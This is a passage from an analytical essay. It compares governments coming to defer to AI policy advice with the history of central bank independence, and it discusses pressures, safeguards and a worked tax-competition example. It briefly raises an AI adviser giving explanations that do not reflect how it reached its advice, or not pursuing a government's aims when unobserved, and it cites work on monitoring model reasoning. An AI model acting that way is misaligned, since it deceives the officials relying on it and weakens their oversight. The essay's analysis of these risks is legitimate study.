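Kulveit and colleagues also explain why good advice might still leave citizens worse off. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff the administration and serve in the army, which gives them a reason besides elections to treat people well. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to answer to them less. If AI did most of the work and produced most of the tax revenue, other governments might also become less answerable to their citizens. Central bank independence did not create this risk, because the state still depended on taxpayers as much as before.

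Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a country could protect itself by abstaining. Limiting AI would mean giving up some of its economic benefits, and if only some countries did so, the strongest economies might be the ones where people had the least say. They cite a 2024 article by the political scientist Morgan MacInnes and others, which argues that between competing states "what is effective becomes mandatory", whether or not it is good for people. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that limits would need international agreement.

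This argument rests on incentives and includes no case of a government that lost ground by ignoring AI advice. Competition also puts less pressure on states than on companies, because a badly governed country usually survives with poorer citizens, while a badly run company goes bankrupt. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That is a fair objection to a forecast that humanity will permanently lose influence, but deference to policy advice needs much less progress, since the advice only has to be better than the briefing an official would otherwise have written.

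Politicians may defer to AI advice without first seeing any real loss from holding back. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026), a paper on replacing workers with AI, argues that rivalry between countries lets people portray caution as weakness. A minister might then defer to avoid being accused of falling behind.

### The steps against the central bank record

Governments made central banks independent without waiting for proof that it worked. Most of the reforms came in new and democratising states, where the statistical evidence of a benefit was weakest. Governments might likewise defer to AI before its advice is better than their officials'. AI is catching up with the best human forecasters in forecasting contests, but no contest tests how well it chooses policies.

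Governments also did not need to see their rivals benefit from central bank independence before adopting it. Economists estimated the savings on government borrowing only long after the main wave of reforms, and Polillo and Guillén linked reform to what a country's trade rivals had done, not to how well it had worked. The gain from AI advice would be even harder to measure, since finance ministries rarely reveal which parts of a budget came from a model.

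Deference to AI advice might be harder to notice than central bank independence. Investors lowered their forecasts of British inflation on 6 May 1997 because Gordon Brown announced the Bank of England's independence. A minister who gradually starts accepting an AI system's recommendations makes no such announcement, so investors would have nothing to react to.

Investors can, however, notice when a government refuses advice. In September 2022 Liz Truss's government in Britain announced £45 billion of tax cuts after turning down a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official budget watchdog. The yield on 30-year government bonds rose by more than a percentage point within a week, and Truss resigned the next month. The size of the tax cuts and forced selling by pension funds caused much of the damage, so it is unclear how much the missing forecast contributed by itself.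 But the episode is a better precedent for deference to AI advice than any central bank law, because the government was legally free to ignore the watchdog. Parliament has since passed a law ensuring that the watchdog can assess any major tax or spending plan.

The consequences of refusing central bank independence depended on what a country needed from others. Brazil went decades without a law granting it and Australia still has none by Garriga's scoring, while Korea, which was running out of dollars, promised one within weeks. Judging by this record, a rich government that borrows in its own currency could ignore AI advice for a long time. Defence may be different, since a country that loses a war cannot catch up by adopting better advice later. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that states in an AI arms race could lose control of the technology altogether.

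The central bank record gives the least support to the last step, that politicians will defer while keeping the right to refuse. From 1994 to 1997, Britain published the Bank of England's advice on interest rates but left the decision to the chancellor, and Kenneth Clarke overruled the governor as an election approached. Other governments that kept legal or practical control over their central bank governors, such as those of Brazil and Turkey, eventually used it. But Clarke had Treasury economists who could help him argue with the Bank. A minister whose department had stopped employing such people would find it harder to disagree with AI advice.

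### Who would apply the pressure

Investors could press governments to follow AI advice without knowing whether officials had deferred to it. A bank could use its own AI system to assess a government's budget and charge more for loans if the plans looked unsound, and a credit-rating agency could do the same and lower the government's rating. Finance ministers would then have a reason to anticipate these assessments when writing budgets. Nobody has shown that this is happening. If it did happen, it would most affect governments that borrow heavily in foreign currencies, as the pressure for central bank independence did.

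The IMF could ask a borrower to use AI in tax collection or to have an AI system check its forecasts. It could verify that a government had bought the software but not that ministers followed its advice. Most of the IMF's conditions on central bank laws seem to have made little difference, even though anyone can read those laws. A lender would do better to require a government to publish the advice and explain each rejection. That would also make the advice harder to refuse, because the lender could delay the next payment if it found an explanation weak.

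The nearest equivalent to the courses that trained post-communist central bankers is the ordinary spread of working habits among civil servants, who now exchange templates and prompts, attend courses on AI and use the same few commercial products. These habits can spread without threats or a minister's decision. American states that copied one another's school guidance on AI show how easily this happens. The habits could also spread much further than the central bankers' training did, because a government employs far more people than its central bank.

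Governments that want to look modern would copy their peers. The United Arab Emirates has made AI advice to its cabinet part of its international image, and Albania appointed a virtual minister while trying to join the European Union. Another Gulf country might try to catch up with the Emirates, as developing countries did with neighbours whose central banks were more independent. But governments that copy for appearance may buy the system and ignore its advice, just as some governments passed laws making their central banks independent and kept telling the governor what to do.

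Habit and imitation are therefore more likely than investors or lenders to spread the use of AI advice, at least at first. Investors and lenders would matter more if governments began to publish the advice.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Governments make central banks independent because they have trouble committing to a policy, whereas they seek AI advice because they lack knowledge. In *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, published in The Regulatory Review, Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues that expertise alone cannot justify giving a decision to an independent body, because experts could publish their advice and leave politicians to decide. He argues that the justification is the need to commit to a goal that most people share. By this reasoning, better AI advice gives governments a reason to consider it but no reason to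 bind themselves to follow it. Deference to AI should therefore be easier to start than central bank independence was, and easier to abandon.

Voters can check the results of monetary policy because statistics offices publish inflation figures every month. Most policies have no comparable measure. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) points out that in diplomacy and war, mistakes may be impossible to reverse, and governments cannot run trials during a crisis and don't like to admit error. Where nobody can measure results, competition can only reward advice for looking good, or governments for looking advanced when they take it.

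However, the contrast is weaker than central bankers make it sound. In *Central Banks* (2025), the political theorist Jens van 't Klooster shows that most legal mandates are vague and that central bankers fill in the details themselves. Among the major central banks, only the Bank of England receives a numerical target from its government. Technical decisions also affect people's wealth. By one estimate he cites, the Bank of England's bond purchases added about £3,000 to the average wealth of the poorest tenth of British households and £350,000 to that of the richest tenth. An AI adviser's recommendations on tax or pensions would contain similar choices, and a minister who regarded the recommendations as technical might make those choices without noticing.

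Central bank independence begins with a statute, but deference to AI advice can grow without any formal decision. According to *The Chancellor Trap* (2026), power could pass from rulers to the automated systems that prepare reports, write first drafts and decide which information reaches whom. The paper's example is Robodebt, an automated Australian scheme that demanded repayments from welfare claimants. The scheme treated its calculations as correct unless claimants proved otherwise and, on the paper's account, kept their complaints from the cabinet until the scandal led to a royal commission. But the scheme relied on crude averaging of people's incomes. The royal commission also found that officials had received legal advice against the method before it began and that the cabinet did not hear of it, so people did at least as much of the filtering as the software.

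Nevertheless, if officials come to defer to AI advice out of habit, opponents will have no bill to vote down and parliament will have no law to repeal. The Federal Reserve's independence rests partly on statute, which critics can try to change. Lisa Cook kept her seat on its board because a statute required the president to have cause to remove her.

Governors also explain their decisions in terms that other economists can judge. These explanations can be self-serving. Van 't Klooster recalls that Milton Friedman read decades of the Federal Reserve's annual reports and found that they described monetary policy as powerful in good years and weak in bad ones. Friedman could see this because he understood the subject and had the reports. An AI system can also explain its advice clearly, but the explanation may not reflect how it arrived at that advice. Economists could then show that the stated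 reasons were bad without knowing whether the advice was bad too.

A country's central bank is usually its own institution, while its AI adviser may belong to a foreign company. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) cites work by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman on how states use companies' infrastructure and supply chains as weapons. A foreign government could order the company to cut off access during a dispute, or the company could change the model without telling its customers. France was in a somewhat similar position when it followed the Bundesbank's interest rates for years, and it pushed for a European central bank partly to gain a vote on rates. Countries that rely on a foreign AI adviser might also demand some control over it, but they would have less to bargain with than France did.

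Many governments might also use the same model. Suppose that ten governments each have a 10 per cent chance of making a particular serious mistake. The chance that all ten make it is one in ten billion if they judge independently, but one in ten if they all follow a model with the same 10 per cent chance of error. Real governments have never been fully independent, and in the 1970s several acted on the same mistaken belief about unemployment. But some countries resisted the inflation of that decade better than others, and economists learned from comparing them. They could not make such comparisons if every government took the same advice.

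Politicians kept control of most other decisions when they gave up interest rates. They have created other independent bodies, and Tucker's lecture slides based on his book *Unelected Power* (2018) list Britain's regulators of financial conduct, communications and utilities among them. But almost no government has handed over taxes or welfare benefits, which determine who gets what. The central bank record is therefore a poor guide to whether voters would tolerate deference on those subjects. An AI system that can advise on interest rates can also advise on pensions, so somebody would have to decide deliberately where deference to it stops.

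### Borrowing the safeguards

Countries that took care in delegating decisions on interest rates kept three safeguards, and the British reform of 1997 is the clearest example. The government set the target, could override the Bank of England in an emergency and required it to publish its reasons. Tucker, van 't Klooster and the lawyer Nicholas Caputo offer different grounds for deciding whether such safeguards would work for AI.

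Tucker would delegate a decision only if the public broadly agrees on its purpose, politicians have trouble keeping their promises about it, and it involves no big choices about distribution or basic values. He says tax and social security fail these tests. He would give the independent body a clear objective that outsiders can monitor. Its members would deliberate and cast one vote each, which exposes disagreement, and they would publish the principles that guide their discretion. The law would settle in advance what happens if an emergency takes the body to the edge of its powers.

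Van 't Klooster's *The Ethics of Delegating Monetary Policy* (2020) argues that no subject is in principle off limits for delegation, but that elected governments should decide what to delegate and justify their decision to voters. They have to weigh the loss of economic sovereignty (their power to achieve their own economic aims) against the improvement in policy. They should ask which policies they could no longer pursue, whether they would have wanted to, and why experts should be expected to do better. The experts need technical competence, which is knowledge of how to reach a goal, and moral competence, which is the motivation to pursue the right one.

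He argues that the usual arguments for independence no longer hold, because central banks have taken on more goals and more powerful tools since 2008. He takes no position on whether those arguments were ever good enough. Central bank staff also have narrow backgrounds. He cites a study of 20 central banks between 1950 and 2000 in which 47 per cent of board members had never worked outside finance or bureaucracy. An AI system trained on a large share of everything people have written has a broader background in one sense. But developers can test whether it answers economic questions correctly much more easily than they can test whether it would pursue a government's aims when nobody was checking.

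Tucker and van 't Klooster disagree about who may decide what, but both require an elected legislature to decide this openly. Deference that grows out of habit does not meet that requirement, however good the advice is, because nobody decides to adopt it.

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks to administrative law, which lets legislatures and courts supervise agencies that have more expertise and may pursue their own aims. American courts often cannot tell whether an agency's technical decision is correct, but they can check whether it considered the evidence and gave its real reasons rather than plausible ones invented afterwards. The law also limits what Congress can delegate and requires agencies to invite public comments before they issue rules. Caputo, who writes about using AI to regulate AI, suggests similar rules for AI systems. He would consider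 reserving some choices for humans, such as when a risk becomes critical and how armies may use autonomous weapons.

The requirement to give the real reasons is the hardest of these rules to apply to AI. A court can demand an agency's files, but the closest equivalent for an AI system is billions of numbers, and researchers can so far interpret only some of what they do. Caputo hopes that better methods of inspecting models and monitoring the reasoning they write out before answering could eventually reveal more than courts learn about human agencies, though he describes his analysis as preliminary.

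Setting a target would work for narrow tasks, such as forecasting tax receipts, where a government can say exactly what it wants and later check the result. A whole budget has no single target. Governments could easily keep an override, since deference by definition leaves the right to refuse, but officials might stop using it. Governments would need rules that made accepting the advice more demanding. They could require officials to write down their own judgement before seeing the AI system's, then publish how often the two differed and which one ministers followed. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes that emergency AI systems should expire automatically unless lawmakers renew them, and that independent boards should be able to withdraw permission to use them. Both ideas would force a government to decide at regular intervals whether it still wanted the adviser.

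A government that follows such rules will act more slowly than a rival that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues expect the temptation to evade a limit on AI to grow with the benefits the limit sacrifices. For central banks, competition supported the safeguard, because governments borrowed more cheaply where central banks were more open. Competition might do the same for AI advice if lenders came to trust budgets more when they could read the advice behind them, but it would weaken the safeguards if lenders cared only about speed.

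### A finance ministry whose rivals follow the adviser

In each of three hypothetical countries of equal size, companies make $40 billion a year in profits and pay 25 per cent tax, so each government collects $10 billion. Multinationals make $12 billion of each country's profits and will move those profits to wherever the tax rate is lowest.

One finance ministry asks an AI adviser how to raise more money from companies, and the adviser recommends cutting the corporate tax rate to 20 per cent. The table shows what happens as the other ministries respond.

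| Countries that have cut to 20% | Revenue of each country that cut | Revenue of each country still at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | $10.0 billion |
| One | $12.8 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Two | $9.2 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Three | $8.0 billion | – |

The first country gains $2.8 billion. The second country's adviser then recommends a cut, which raises its revenue from $7 billion to $9.2 billion. The third country's minister thinks companies should pay 25 per cent, and her officials have warned that a cut would start a race to lower rates. Her adviser forecasts that matching the rivals' rates would raise revenue from $7 billion to $8 billion. She refuses for a year while the opposition asks where the missing $3 billion went, then gives way.

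The adviser's forecasts were accurate every time, and the cautious officials were right too, yet all three governments ended up with $2 billion a year less than they started with. This could not easily have happened with central bank independence, because one country's low inflation does not create inflation next door. In taxation, each government can follow good advice and all of them can end up worse off. Tax also fails Tucker's test for delegation, and the minister kept full control of it, but the rate still ended up where the adviser had recommended.

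Her officials could have challenged the estimate that $12 billion would move. If the true figure were $4 billion, a country that kept its rate at 25 per cent while the others cut would collect $9 billion, more than the $8 billion it would get by joining them. The two choices would raise the same revenue if $8 billion would move. A ministry that still employed tax economists could compare the adviser's estimate with companies' past behaviour, and if it published the estimate, academics could do the same. But if all three ministries relied on one model that overestimated the figure, and all cut their rates in the same year, each would collect $8 billion, as forecast, and none would find out that staying at 25 per cent would have raised more.

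Even if the estimate is right, keeping the higher rate costs the third country only $1 billion a year. The minister may reasonably think a fairer tax is worth that much, and voters can remove her if they disagree. The adviser's answer cannot settle that question, because she asked only about revenue.

She could also have asked what all three governments should do together. The best answer would have been an agreement not to go below 25 per cent, which would have kept $10 billion for each of them. Governments competed to cut their tax rates for decades without AI advice, and in 2021 more than 130 of them agreed on a minimum tax of 15 per cent for large multinationals.
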